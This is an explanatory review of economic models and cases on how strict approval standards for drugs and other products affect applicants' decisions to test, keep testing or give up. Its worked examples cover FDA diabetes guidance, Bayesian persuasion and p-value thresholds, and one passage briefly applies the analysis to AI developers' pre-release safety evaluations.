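# How Strict Approval Standards Affect Whether Applicants Test at All

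## The applicant's choice to test, continue or give up

Approval regulation bars a company from selling a product until a public authority has accepted evidence that it works or is safe. In most such systems, the company produces and pays for the evidence itself. Prescription medicines are the best-known case. One question for economists and political scientists who study these systems is how testing changes when the authority requires stronger proof. Companies often test more. But a company can also give up because the proof would now cost more than the product is likely to earn, and the stricter rule then leaves the authority with less evidence than a looser one would have.

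### A diabetes drug and a new demand

In December 2007 the Japanese drug company Takeda applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell alogliptin, a pill that lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. Until then, companies had won approval for such drugs mainly by showing that they lowered blood sugar. But earlier that year a pooled analysis of 42 trials had suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, raised the risk of heart attack by 43%, and in December 2008 the FDA issued new guidance (reprinted in FDA, 2018). It asked companies to show before approval that a new diabetes drug did not raise cardiovascular risk beyond a set limit. The limit applied to the risk ratio, which is the risk among patients on the drug divided by the risk among those on the comparison treatment. The upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of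 values that fit the data, had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3.

Alogliptin's trials recorded 18 cardiovascular events. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that the FDA then indicated it might not approve the drug because the heart data were insufficient.

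A company in this position can run a larger trial, run a trial of the old size and accept worse odds, or drop the drug. By a rough calculation, a drug with no effect on the heart, tested in a trial with two arms of equal size, would meet the 1.8 limit only about one time in four with 18 events, because so few events leave the confidence interval very wide. With 122 events, it would meet the limit nine times in ten. (The calculation takes the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio as 2 divided by the square root of the number of events.) The pre-approval trial of semaglutide, a later diabetes drug, required at least 122 events and enrolled 3,297 patients.

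Alogliptin went into a larger trial, which recorded 621 events, but this route is expensive. Under the guidance, trials were expected to last two years or more instead of the usual three to six months, and an Eli Lilly executive quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive acknowledged that the cost of a development programme might double. A commentary from the year of the guidance, *Assessing the Cardiovascular Safety of Diabetes Therapies* (2008), warned that companies might instead slow or discontinue development, as had happened with muraglitazar. In the muraglitazar trials, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug had died or had a heart attack or stroke, against 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups. The risk ratio was 2.23, with an interval from 1.07 to 4.66, so the true increase could have been very small or very large.

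### Beliefs, standards and mistakes

The applicant wants approval, pays for the tests and may give up. The regulator decides whether to approve the product based on the applicant's evidence. Neither knows for certain whether the product is good, so each assigns a probability that it is. This probability is called the prior before the test results arrive and the posterior afterwards. The approval standard is the strength of evidence the regulator requires. It may be a minimum posterior or a statistical threshold, such as the 1.8 limit or a maximum p-value (the probability of results at least as favourable if the product did not work).

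Bayes's rule turns a prior into a posterior. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate drugs are good, so the prior for each is 30%. A good drug succeeds in a trial 80% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If every company runs one trial, 240 good drugs and 70 bad ones succeed. The posterior probability that a drug is good after a success is 240 out of 310, or 77%. After a failure it is 60 out of 690, or 9%. If the successful drugs were tested again, 192 good ones and 7 bad ones would succeed a second time, and the posterior for those would be 96%.

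If the regulator counts the harm of approving a bad drug as three times the benefit of approving a good one, its break-even belief is a posterior probability of 75% that the drug is good. One successful trial is enough to meet a standard set at that level, while a standard of 90% requires two.

A false approval is the approval of a bad product, which statisticians call a type I error. A lost good product is one that the regulator rejects or that the applicant abandons or never submits. In textbooks, a type II error usually means only the rejection. If every company keeps testing until its drug fails or wins approval, the move from 75% to 90% cuts false approvals from 70 to 7 and raises lost good products from 60 to 108. A regulator might well accept that exchange, but companies may not all keep testing.

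### Starting, testing more and stopping

Suppose that approval is worth $100 million to the company, that each trial costs $25 million and, for simplicity, that a failed trial ends the project.

The company decides whether to participate, meaning whether to start testing at all, before any evidence exists. Under the 75% standard, it would spend $25 million for a 31% chance of approval, which is worth $31 million, so it goes ahead. Under the 90% standard, it needs two successful trials. Its 20% chance of getting them is worth about $20 million, but it would spend almost $33 million on average, since it pays for the second trial only if the first succeeds. It therefore never starts, and if the same is true of all 1,000 drugs, the regulator approves none of the 300 good ones.

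A stricter standard can also increase testing effort, the amount of evidence that a participating applicant collects. If approval is worth $200 million, the prospect of two successes has an expected value of about $40 million, so the company still begins testing. It now runs a second trial whenever the first succeeds, whereas before it would have stopped after one. The same change in the standard therefore leads to more testing of this drug and no testing of the less valuable one.

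An applicant also chooses when to stop. If the company with the $100 million drug had already completed one successful trial when the regulator raised the standard, it could not recover the $25 million it had spent. A second trial would cost another $25 million and have a 64% chance of success, for an expected return of $64 million, so the company would continue a project that it would not have started under the new standard. Takeda was in a similar position, having completed its trials and filed its application. A company whose first trial had failed would have less reason to continue. Its next trial would have a 16% chance of success, and even a success would raise the posterior only to 43%. The posterior at which an applicant gives up is its abandonment point. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) prove for a more general model that a tougher standard raises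 this point.

Companies that fall short of a standard often continue. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew a US application for a lung cancer drug after the FDA found their mid-stage data insufficient. They had nearly finished enrolling patients in a larger trial and plan to apply again with its results (Choudhury, *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy*). The biotechnology company Disc got further, reporting success in a late-stage trial months after the FDA rejected its drug for a rare light-sensitivity disease (Alvarado, 2026, *Disc's once-spurned rare disease drug to get a second chance at approval*).

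### When a standard can deter testing

Henry and Ottaviani start from a case where the difficulty does not arise. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald analysed a single decision-maker who pays for each piece of evidence, decides when to stop, and bears the consequences of approving or rejecting. This person weighs the cost of one more test against the value of a better decision. Henry and Ottaviani split this role between an applicant and a regulator. The applicant pays for research and receives a fixed benefit from approval, whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one, and pays nothing for the research.

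Three conditions produce the problem. The applicant pays for the tests, so it ignores what the results are worth to everyone else. It gains from approval even if the product is bad, so it values evidence only as a means of persuasion. And nobody can force it to continue testing.

The condition that the applicant gains from bad products is probably stronger than necessary. Lawsuits and damaged reputations make a bad product less profitable, and Henry and Ottaviani note that their model can include such losses. Carpenter and Ting assume in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) that the firm's profit rises with the quality of its product. The firm and the regulator still conflict because the regulator demands a higher quality than the firm needs to make a profit.

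The US drug law of 1962 gave the FDA more control over testing, but the agency still cannot make a company finish developing a drug that it would rather drop. Even after approval, getting evidence from companies is difficult. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many FDA-ordered studies of marketed products were behind schedule or overdue.

An AI developer faces similar incentives if it must show that a model is safe before releasing it. It pays for the evaluations and earns revenue from release even if the model later turns out to be dangerous. It can also shelve the model or keep it for internal use. How closely a particular AI release rule fits this pattern depends on who runs the tests and whether the developer can release without approval.

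### Products that the regulator never sees

The numerical example can show how a stricter standard looks to a regulator who sees only the applications. Suppose there are 1,000 drugs worth $100 million each and 1,000 worth $200 million each, with 300 good ones in each group. Under the 75% standard, the companies run 2,000 trials and the regulator approves 620 drugs, of which 140 are bad. Under the 90% standard, they run 1,310 trials and it approves 199, of which 7 are bad. Every application now contains two successful trials instead of one, and the share of bad drugs among approvals has fallen from 23% to under 4%. The reform looks very successful from the applications alone, but the number of good drugs lost has risen from 120 to 408, and 300 of those never entered a trial.

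Carpenter and Ting point out that a regulator's caseload depends on what firms expect the regulator to do. Their data on US drug development give some idea of how many drugs companies don't submit. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable records that had reached human testing, companies eventually submitted 2,789, or 16.7%, to the FDA. The others were abandoned or in limbo. Many were surely bad drugs that their makers were right to drop, and some presumably lost their funding or had too small a market. Others may have been good drugs that were too expensive to prove, but the counts don't show how many drugs fall into each group.

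Companies occasionally explain publicly why they gave up on a drug. Odonate Therapeutics concluded after a meeting with the FDA that its data on tesetaxel, a breast cancer drug, were unlikely to support approval. It dropped the drug before applying and decided to wind up the company, according to The Pharma Letter's *Odonate falls as it discontinues tesetaxel development*. Fulcrum Therapeutics gave up pociredir, a sickle cell drug, at an early trial stage in 2026, after the FDA raised concerns about cancer risk in drugs with the same target. Fulcrum was not short of money, with $333.3 million in hand according to BioSpace's *Fulcrum tanks as cancer concerns stymie sickle cell asset, trigger business reorg*. Neither drug would appear as an approval or a rejection in a count of FDA decisions. The decision to drop either one may have been right. These cases are easy to find because both companies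 had shareholders to inform and had already met the regulator. An idea that a company shelves before the first trial may leave no public trace.

False approvals are much easier to detect than wrongful rejections. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes in patients who took it, and an FDA epidemiologist suggested in a memorandum that the drug had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. As an example of the opposite mistake, critics of the FDA cite the late arrival of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, in the United States. One critic estimated that the delay caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting observe that the estimate lacked a rigorous method and that they knew of no replication. Even a rough estimate requires evidence about the drug, and there is none for a drug that companies drop everywhere.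 Carpenter and Ting confined their own statistical work to false approvals partly because wrongly rejected drugs are almost impossible to identify.

The difference in visibility may also affect where regulators set the standard. The Cato Institute (2016), a think tank critical of the FDA, argues that type II errors are "usually a media non-event" and that manufacturers hesitate to antagonise the agency by complaining. Cato is an advocate, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

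The diabetes guidance is hard to judge for this reason. By 2018 companies had completed eight trials under it, and none found excess cardiovascular risk. Perhaps the drugs would have been just as safe without the guidance, or perhaps, before any trial began, it had led companies to drop the drugs they expected to fail. In March 2020 the FDA proposed a broader approach to safety testing for these drugs, as Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*.

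### What models, laboratory games and records can show

Models can show the conditions under which testing is worthwhile, but not how many real drugs meet them. With the figures used above, a 90% standard stops all testing of drugs worth less than about $165 million and leaves testing worthwhile for those worth more. The conclusions can also depend on details. In Carpenter and Ting's model, false approvals are more common among large firms' products when testing is short, and the pattern reverses when testing is long.

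Laboratory games test whether people behave as the models assume. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2018) designed a game in which a researcher tries to persuade an evaluator that a treatment works, and the two have different interests and information. An experimenter who sets the true quality and the cost of evidence can count lost good products directly, which no drug regulator can do. Henry and Ottaviani cite an earlier experiment by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey to support their claim that applicants quit after less bad news when approval requires more evidence. Such games have small stakes and simple choices, so they are a poor guide to how many drug projects a new rule would end.

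Only records of real approvals and development programmes can show the size of the effect, and they are hard to interpret. BioCentury's *CVOT damage in diabetes* reported that the development of new diabetes therapies had slowed since the 2008 guidance. But companies may have turned away from diabetes for other reasons, such as competition from drugs already on sale, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule this out. A comparison with drug classes that the guidance did not cover would be more informative.

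## One-shot models: why testing rises with the standard and then stops

The drug companies in the numerical example chose only whether to run a trial whose design was fixed. Real applicants also choose the number of patients, the comparison treatment and the outcome to measure, and they usually know what the regulator will demand when they do so. One-shot models give the applicant this freedom but let it act only once. It designs one test or none, and the regulator decides on the result. (Testing in stages needs a different kind of model.)

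### Designing a test to meet the standard

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is the usual starting point, and its main example is a criminal case. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both initially believe the probability of guilt is 30%, and the judge convicts if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report everything the investigation finds.

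An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 1,000 defendants, this investigation incriminates all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she convicts all 600 because the evidence gives her no reason to acquit.

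An applicant for approval is in the prosecutor's position. Its best chance of success follows from Bayes's rule, which requires the posteriors a test can produce, weighted by their probabilities, to average to the prior. Otherwise the two sides could predict which way the test would move their beliefs on average, and they should already have moved them.

The prior is q, the approval standard is S and the probability of approval is a. The posterior is at least S after a result that wins approval and at least zero after any other result, so the average posterior is at least a × S. The average posterior must equal the prior, so the probability of approval cannot be higher than q/S.

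To reach this limit, the applicant needs a test that leaves the posterior at exactly S after a success and at zero after a failure. Every good product must pass, and bad products must pass just often enough to bring the posterior down to S. With a prior of 0.3, three in seven bad products pass when the standard is 0.5, two in seven when it is 0.6, one in seven when it is 0.75, and none when it is 1. So a higher standard makes the applicant choose a more discriminating test and cuts the chance of approval, from 60% to 50%, 40% and 30%.

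Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating gives the persuading side a better result, so q/S is a ceiling on the chance of success. The trial in the earlier drug example had a 31% chance of success, below the 39% ceiling that a freely designed test aimed at the same 77% posterior would reach.

The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She acquits 400 defendants, all correctly, and convicts 600, half of them correctly, so she is right 70% of the time. She would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone without seeing any evidence. A regulator that sets its standard at its break-even belief also gains nothing, because the applicant will supply just enough evidence to make approval no worse than rejection. To benefit from the tests, the regulator has to require more evidence than it needs to justify a single approval.

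The result depends on the assumption that the applicant cannot distort the test's findings. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider drug trials a good approximation, since companies must submit the design to the FDA in advance and departing from it invalidates the study. They also prove that the outcome is the same if the applicant can withhold findings, provided the regulator knows which test the applicant ran and can verify whatever the applicant reports. The assumption that the applicant has complete control over the design is less realistic. No company can order a trial that passes every good drug and exactly one in seven bad ones, and regulators can refuse designs they consider too lenient.

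### When the test costs money

Testing is free in this model, so an applicant facing a standard S above the prior q always tests. Suppose instead that any test costs a fixed amount K and that approval is worth v to the applicant. Testing then has an expected benefit of vq/S, so the applicant tests only if vq/S is at least K, which means the standard can be no higher than vq/K.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the prior is 0.3, approval is worth 100 to the applicant and a test costs 40. At a standard of 0.5, the applicant has a 60% chance of approval, so it tests and expects to gain 20. At 0.75, its chance falls to 40% and it just breaks even. At 0.8, its chance is 37.5%, so it would expect to lose money by testing and does not test.

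Of 1,000 such products, the regulator approves 400 at a standard of 0.75, 300 good and 100 bad. No good product is lost at any standard up to 0.75, because the applicant's test passes every good one. At 0.76 the regulator approves none, so all 300 good products are lost.

A standard can also be too low to produce any testing. If it is 0.3 or less, the prior already meets it, and the applicant can get approval without testing. The regulator would then approve all 1,000 products, 700 of them bad. In this example, applicants test only when the standard is above 0.3 and at most 0.75. As the standard rises through that range, the share of bad products that the test catches grows from almost none to six in seven.

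*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses the case where the applicant and the regulator disagree about the prior. In the illustration, if the regulator's probability stays at 0.3, an applicant that puts it at 0.5 would test under any standard, since even a perfect test would be worth 50 to it. An applicant that puts it at 0.2 would not test once the standard passed 0.63. Strict standards may therefore deter all but the optimistic applicants, which helps only if the optimists tend to be right.

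### What happens if the applicant does nothing

Both limits on testing have the same explanation, which comes from work on government agencies. Stephenson (2008), in *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law*, studies an agency that wants to take some action and a court that can demand evidence before allowing it. The agency corresponds to the applicant and the court to the regulator. In a 2011 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Stephenson explains that the agency has a default payoff, which it gets if it does no research. It does research if that raises its expected payoff above the default by more than the research costs.

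In the illustration, an applicant facing a standard of 0.3 or less has a default payoff of 100, which research can't increase. When the standard is slightly above 0.3, the default payoff is zero and a test that just meets the standard is worth nearly 100, so the incentive to test is strongest. Raising the standard further leaves the default payoff at zero but reduces the value of the test, to 60 at a standard of 0.5 and 40 at 0.75.

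Stephenson gives the example of an agency that wants to require a new car safety technology. It will study the technology more carefully if it must provide "clear and convincing evidence" than under a weaker standard. But if the standard becomes too hard to meet, the agency is "better off not even trying". And if the agency is content with the status quo and can keep it by doing nothing, a tougher standard for change can, from the start, weaken its incentive to study the technology.

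Stephenson thinks something like this happened in American car safety. He cites a history by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, which suggests that courts demanded increasingly rigorous evidence for design standards until the Department of Transportation abandoned the standards and turned to recalling unsafe models already on sale. Stephenson calls recalls less efficient. One history of one agency is weak evidence, but in their account the agency kept regulating by a different method. Applicants can also adapt, by switching to products for which the regulator requires less evidence.

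Another of Stephenson's examples shows how research can rise and then fall even when nobody sets a standard of proof. An agency is considering a pollution rule whose benefit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The agency puts the rule's cost at 40, and the legislature puts it at 60. If the agency already knew the benefit, the legislature could add a procedural burden of 20 so that the agency adopted the rule only when the benefit was above 60. But the agency has the most reason to find out the benefit when the burden is 10, because it is then undecided between adopting the rule and dropping it.

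Knowing the benefit is worth 8 to the agency with no burden, 12.5 with a burden of 10, and 8 with a burden of 20. If a study costs 10, the agency carries it out only under the burden of 10. It will then adopt some rules with benefits between 50 and 60, which the legislature would rather not have, but the legislature's expected gain is still 7.5. Under the burden of 20, the agency does no study and adopts no rule, so the legislature gains nothing.

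These results hold only if a court or legislature can fix its terms in advance, and a standard of proof also requires someone able to judge the evidence. The agency in the pollution example values information for its own sake because it cares whether the rule is a good one. In approval regulation, an applicant that profits equally from good and bad products does not value information in this way, so it is probably easier to deter.

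Stephenson also considers a court that makes research effort the condition for acting, whatever the research finds. The nearest equivalent in product approval would be a rule that requires a completed trial of a certain size. Such a rule prevents applicants from relying on a weak test, but they may still decide that the trial costs too much.

### One standard for applicants with different costs

If every applicant had a test cost of 40, the regulator in the illustration could set the standard at exactly 0.75 without deterring anyone from testing. In reality costs differ, so any standard will be too high for some applicants and lower than others would accept.

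Suppose costs are spread evenly between 20 and 50, and every product still has a prior of 0.3 and an approval value of 100. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 1 from approving a bad one, so its break-even belief is 0.5. This table gives the results for 1,000 applicants, again as an illustration.

| Standard | Applicants that test | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Regulator's expected value per product |
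|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 667 | 200 | 67 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 | 444 | 133 | 15 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 333 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 |

A tested product is worth 0.3 × (2 − 1/S) to the regulator, which rises with the standard, S. For standards of 0.6 and above, the share of applicants that test is 1/S − 2/3, which falls as the standard rises. The value multiplied by the share is highest at a standard of exactly 0.75, where a third of the applicants have dropped out.

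The best standard is therefore well above the level at which the first applicants leave. Raising the standard from 0.6 to 0.75 loses 100 good products but avoids 133 bad ones, so a regulator that stopped at 0.6 to keep every applicant would do worse. Requiring certainty would be no better than a standard of 0.6, because preventing every false approval would mean losing two thirds of the good products.

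The best standard depends heavily on how much harm a bad product does. If a bad approval caused the regulator a loss of 3 instead of 1, the best standard in this example would be 1, even though it would deter two thirds of the applicants. The result also depends on the assumption that testing costs are unrelated to product quality. If the applicants with high testing costs mostly had bad products, deterring them would do little harm.

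The regulator would do even better by setting a separate standard for each applicant, at the highest level that applicant would tolerate. This would raise its expected value per product from 0.133 to 0.233. But the regulator would have to know each applicant's costs, and every applicant would have a reason to exaggerate them.

All of this requires that the regulator be able to commit to a rule in advance and keep to it once the results are in. Suppose the standard is 0.75 and an applicant arrives with a posterior of 0.6. The regulator gains by approving, since 0.6 is above its break-even belief and the applicant has already paid for the test. If applicants expect the regulator to relax its standard in this way, they will design their tests to reach only 0.5, which gives the outcome in the first row of the table, with as many bad approvals as good ones.

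### When stronger evidence costs more

If the cost of testing is fixed, a very weak test costs as much as a perfect one. This may be roughly true when most of the money goes to setting up the trial, but detecting a small difference usually takes more patients. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) therefore assume that a test costs more the more uncertainty it is expected to remove, and show that their earlier method for finding the best test still works.

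To apply the method to the same example, we can measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 when a product is as likely to be good as bad and 0 when its quality is certain. A prior of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88. We assume that removing one unit of entropy costs 100, the same as the value of approval, so a test that settled the product's quality would cost 88.

The applicant no longer wants a test whose failure proves that the product is bad, because the last step to certainty is expensive and does not raise its chance of approval. At a standard of 0.75, the applicant's best test leaves a 0.20 posterior probability that the product is good after a failure, instead of zero. The chance of approval is then 18%, far below the maximum of q/S, which is 40%, and more than half of the good products fail.

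As the standard rises, the amount that the applicant spends on testing goes up and then comes down gradually. It spends 18 at a standard of 0.5, 20 at 0.6, 14 at 0.75 and only about 2.5 at 0.85, where its chance of approval is under 3%. Above roughly 0.865 it does not test at all. (It tests as long as S × log(S/q) + (1 − S) × log((1 − S)/(1 − q)), with logarithms to base 2, is less than the value of approval divided by the cost of removing one unit of entropy.)

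The signs that a standard is too strict depend on which kind of cost applicants face. If costs are fixed, the sign is fewer applicants. If costs rise with the strength of the evidence, the same number of applicants may keep testing but each spend less, and the early signs are smaller studies and more failures among good products. Real programmes presumably have both kinds of cost, so testing could shrink for a while and then stop abruptly.

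### Setting a minimum for expected welfare

A regulator could also stop relying on a posterior cutoff. In *Designing persuasive experiments*, Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026) cite the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which won authorisation because the posterior probability that its efficacy exceeded 30% was above 99.5%. They find it unclear how regulators should choose such thresholds and doubt that one threshold could suit every product. They also expect companies to exploit any freedom over trial design. Without restrictions, a company would end its trial as soon as the regulator was just willing to approve, much as the prosecutor does.

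Adusumilli and Vemulapati propose that the regulator judge a trial's design before the trial begins. It would calculate the design's expected social welfare, counting both approvals and rejections, and accept any design that reaches a set minimum. The company would then choose whichever acceptable design it preferred. The regulator does not need to know the company's costs, which matters because companies can misstate them and the law often obliges the regulator to treat all applicants alike. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest the expected welfare from a conventional randomised trial as a natural minimum.

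In a numerical study calibrated to past clinical trials, designs chosen in this way needed over 48% fewer patients on average than conventional designs that produced the same welfare, which saved a company nearly $6 million. A reduction of that size could bring back many applicants. If the test in the fixed-cost illustration cost 21 instead of 40, the applicant would test even at a standard of 1. However, these results come from a model that assumes the company and the regulator share a prior, the company keeps to the design it submitted, and beliefs about the treatment follow a normal distribution.

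A welfare minimum can still be too high. In the fixed-cost illustration, a minimum of 0.2 per product limits the applicant to a 40% chance of approval, exactly as a standard of 0.75 does, and an applicant with a test cost of 40 will not test if the minimum is any higher. Adusumilli and Vemulapati's proposal makes a given amount of welfare easier to reach, but they take the minimum as given. They note that the right level depends on how much weight the regulator gives to company profits, incentives for research and the welfare of consumers.

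### A regulator without a prior

All the calculations so far require a prior, which a regulator facing a new kind of product may not have. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator that knows what kinds of firm might apply but not how likely each kind is. Once the product's quality is known, outsiders compare the regulator's decision with the best one it could have made. The regulator's regret is how far its decision falls short of that best one, and it chooses the rule that minimizes its largest possible regret.

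In Malladi's main example, a car maker must show a certain number of trips that its automated vehicle completed without error. It can hide the trips that went wrong, and it collects evidence only if approval is worth the cost. Suppose, again for illustration, that approval is worth 1 and the regulator requires 100 error-free trips. A firm whose cars complete 90% of trips without error, at a cost of 0.008 per trip, expects to spend 0.89, so it applies. Another firm's cars succeed 99% of the time, but each trip costs 0.012. It would expect to spend 1.21, so it doesn't apply. The regulator's worst errors are approving bad products that are cheap to test and deterring good ones that are expensive to test. A higher requirement reduces the first error but increases the second.

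Malladi finds that such a regulator usually does better with partial approval than with a single pass mark. It might allow the vehicles in only some districts, or approve them after a delay. For example, suppose a product could be 3 units better than what is already available or 1 unit worse, and the regulator has no other information. Full approval risks a regret of 1, and rejection risks a regret of 3. If the regulator opens three quarters of the market, its regret is at most 0.75 in either case. When firms can supply evidence, the best rule usually opens more of the market to those that supply more. A firm that could not afford to meet a single high standard may then still test enough to earn partial approval.

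If outsiders also blame the regulator for the cost of testing, the best rule gives every firm a small amount of approval without any evidence, because this reduces the evidence that better firms must produce to set themselves apart. Malladi connects this rule with regulatory sandboxes, which let financial technology companies sell new products on a limited scale. It may also be best never to offer full approval at this stage, because the additional testing would cost more than removing the remaining error is worth.

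These conclusions depend on the regulator having no prior and being open to blame for both kinds of error. Malladi proves that a regulator with a prior gains nothing from partial approval and can use a simple cutoff, as in the table above. A regulator that is never blamed for keeping out a good product can also use a simple cutoff.

Malladi cites Mary Olson (1997) as support for the model. Olson found that FDA review times were related to the ratio of a firm's research spending to its drug sales, but not clearly to research spending alone. This support is weak because Malladi's draft describes the relationship as positive in one place and negative in another. Only a positive relationship would fit the model, in which firms with high costs relative to their benefits wait longer.

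The model also assumes that a product's quality becomes known whatever the regulator decides, for instance because another country approves it. This assumption is reasonable for a drug that one country rejects and another accepts, but much less so for a product that its maker dropped before the first test.

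## Statistical thresholds and who chooses to apply

In most of the one-shot models, the applicant and the regulator share a prior. A strict standard then drives away applicants with expensive tests or small rewards, whose products are no worse than anyone else's. But a company usually knows more about its product than the regulator, for example from animal studies and early trials. If the companies with the worst products are the first to leave, a strict standard improves the mix of products the regulator sees, so some deterrence is useful.

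In most models of this kind, the approval standard is a maximum p-value, or significance level, so a lower limit is stricter. With a limit of 0.05, a useless product passes by chance 5% of the time.

### Making it unprofitable to rely on luck

A company that knows its product is useless can still pay for a trial and hope for a lucky result. Suppose the trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million. If the product has a 5% chance of passing, the expected return is $5 million, half the trial's cost. The company would break even if the chance were 10%.

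Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derives the rule that the significance level should equal the cost of the trial divided by the applicant's benefit from approval. He shows that a regulator that commits to this level screens out every applicant whose product it would not want to approve if it knew what the applicant knows. He puts this level at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug application, compared with the conventional 5%.

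In the one-shot models, testing costs only discouraged testing, but here they usefully separate applicants, because a company with a good drug is more likely to recover its money. If trials were free, nothing would stop a company from testing every product it had in the hope that some would pass by chance.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same $10 million trial to show how the value of approval affects who applies. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, only companies with effective drugs apply. If it is worth $1 billion, a company with an ineffective drug expects to gain $40 million, so it applies too. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the regulator's approvals would then go to ineffective drugs. Cutting an ineffective drug's chance of passing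 to 0.5% would turn the expected gain into an expected loss of $5 million, so these companies would not apply.

A regulator may not know how many bad products companies could submit. Bates and colleagues prove that the rules with the best worst case are then exactly those under which a company cannot expect to profit from an ineffective product. Under any other rule, bad products could outnumber good ones so heavily that approvals would do more harm than good. This is plausible for drugs because companies have many abandoned candidates that they could put into trials. A regulator with a reasonable estimate of the mix of good and bad products might still accept some bad applicants to keep more good ones.

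### What a placebo would earn at the FDA

Bates and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the FDA, which usually expects two successful trials. A p-value limit of 0.05 is normally two-sided, so a placebo has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 0.0625% chance (0.025 × 0.025) of appearing to work in two independent trials. They assume the trials cost $50 million in total.

If approval is worth $10 billion, the placebo's chance of approval is worth 0.000625 × $10 billion, or $6.25 million. After the cost of the trials, the company expects to lose about $44 million. If approval is worth $100 billion, the chance is worth $62.5 million and the company expects to gain about $13 million. It breaks even at $80 billion, which only the most successful drugs reach.

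The table shows their results for this route and for two easier ones.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected result if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter limit | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

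The last route is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial succeeded and another did not. Bates and colleagues worry that accepting weaker evidence more generally would encourage companies to test unpromising drugs.

They deliberately chose a low trial cost, because a company relying on luck would run small, cheap trials. They cite an estimate that Phase III testing costs $255 million on average, and at that cost a company would need a reward of about $408 billion to make running two trials on a placebo worthwhile. Their calculation also leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers that refuse to pay much for a doubtful drug, so the table probably overstates the incentive to test a placebo.

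Tetenov's 15% and the far lower figures in the table apply to different drugs. If a trial costs $50 million, a 15% limit deters companies from testing drugs they know are useless only when approval is worth less than about $333 million. A single limit low enough for the most profitable drugs will therefore be much stricter than necessary for ordinary ones. For example, if approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, a 20% limit is enough to deter these companies, and lowering it to 5% mainly rejects more of the drugs that work.

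To avoid this problem, Bates and colleagues suggest that the regulator cap a company's profit according to its trial results and let the company choose in advance how the cap varies with those results. The regulator would accept any schedule under which a placebo earned, on average, no more than the cost of the trial. A company expecting at most $1 billion from a $10 million trial would choose to earn the full amount if the p-value was below 0.01 and nothing otherwise. A company expecting at most $100 million from the same trial would choose a threshold of 0.10. The regulator would not need to know how profitable either drug was. But the FDA does not control prices or profits, so the proposal would require powers that the agency does not use today.

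### Whether to apply and how many patients to enrol

In these examples, trial size is fixed and a drug either works or does not. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets quality vary by degree and lets the applicant choose how many patients to enrol. The applicant knows its own product's quality, defined as the share of patients in whom it works, while the regulator knows only how quality varies across products. The regulator wants to approve products at least as good as the current treatment (the baseline) and commits to a p-value limit before anyone applies.

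The applicant chooses the most profitable trial size by weighing the cost of more patients against their effect on the chance of approval. It applies if the expected revenue from that trial covers the cost. If the product is worse than the baseline, the best trial is the smallest one allowed, because a larger trial would be more likely to show that the product is worse. If the product is better, the applicant adds patients until another one would cost more than it would add in expected revenue.

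Suppose the current treatment works in 50% of patients and approval is worth $1 billion. A trial costs $40 million plus $100,000 per patient and needs at least 100 patients, so the cheapest trial costs $50 million. The table shows each applicant's best trial and its chance of approval, calculated using Hossain and colleagues' formulas.

| Product works in | Limit of 0.10 | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.01 |
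|---|---|---|---|
| 49% of patients | 100 patients, 7% | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 50% (baseline) | 100 patients, 10% | 100 patients, 5% | Does not apply |
| 51% | 1,080 patients, 27% | 290 patients, 10% | Does not apply |
| 52% | 2,930 patients, 81% | 3,600 patients, 78% | 4,980 patients, 69% |

As the limit becomes stricter, the maker of the 52% product enrols more patients. The maker of the 51% product enrols fewer and eventually runs no trial, because a convincing trial of such a small improvement would cost more than the maker could expect to earn.

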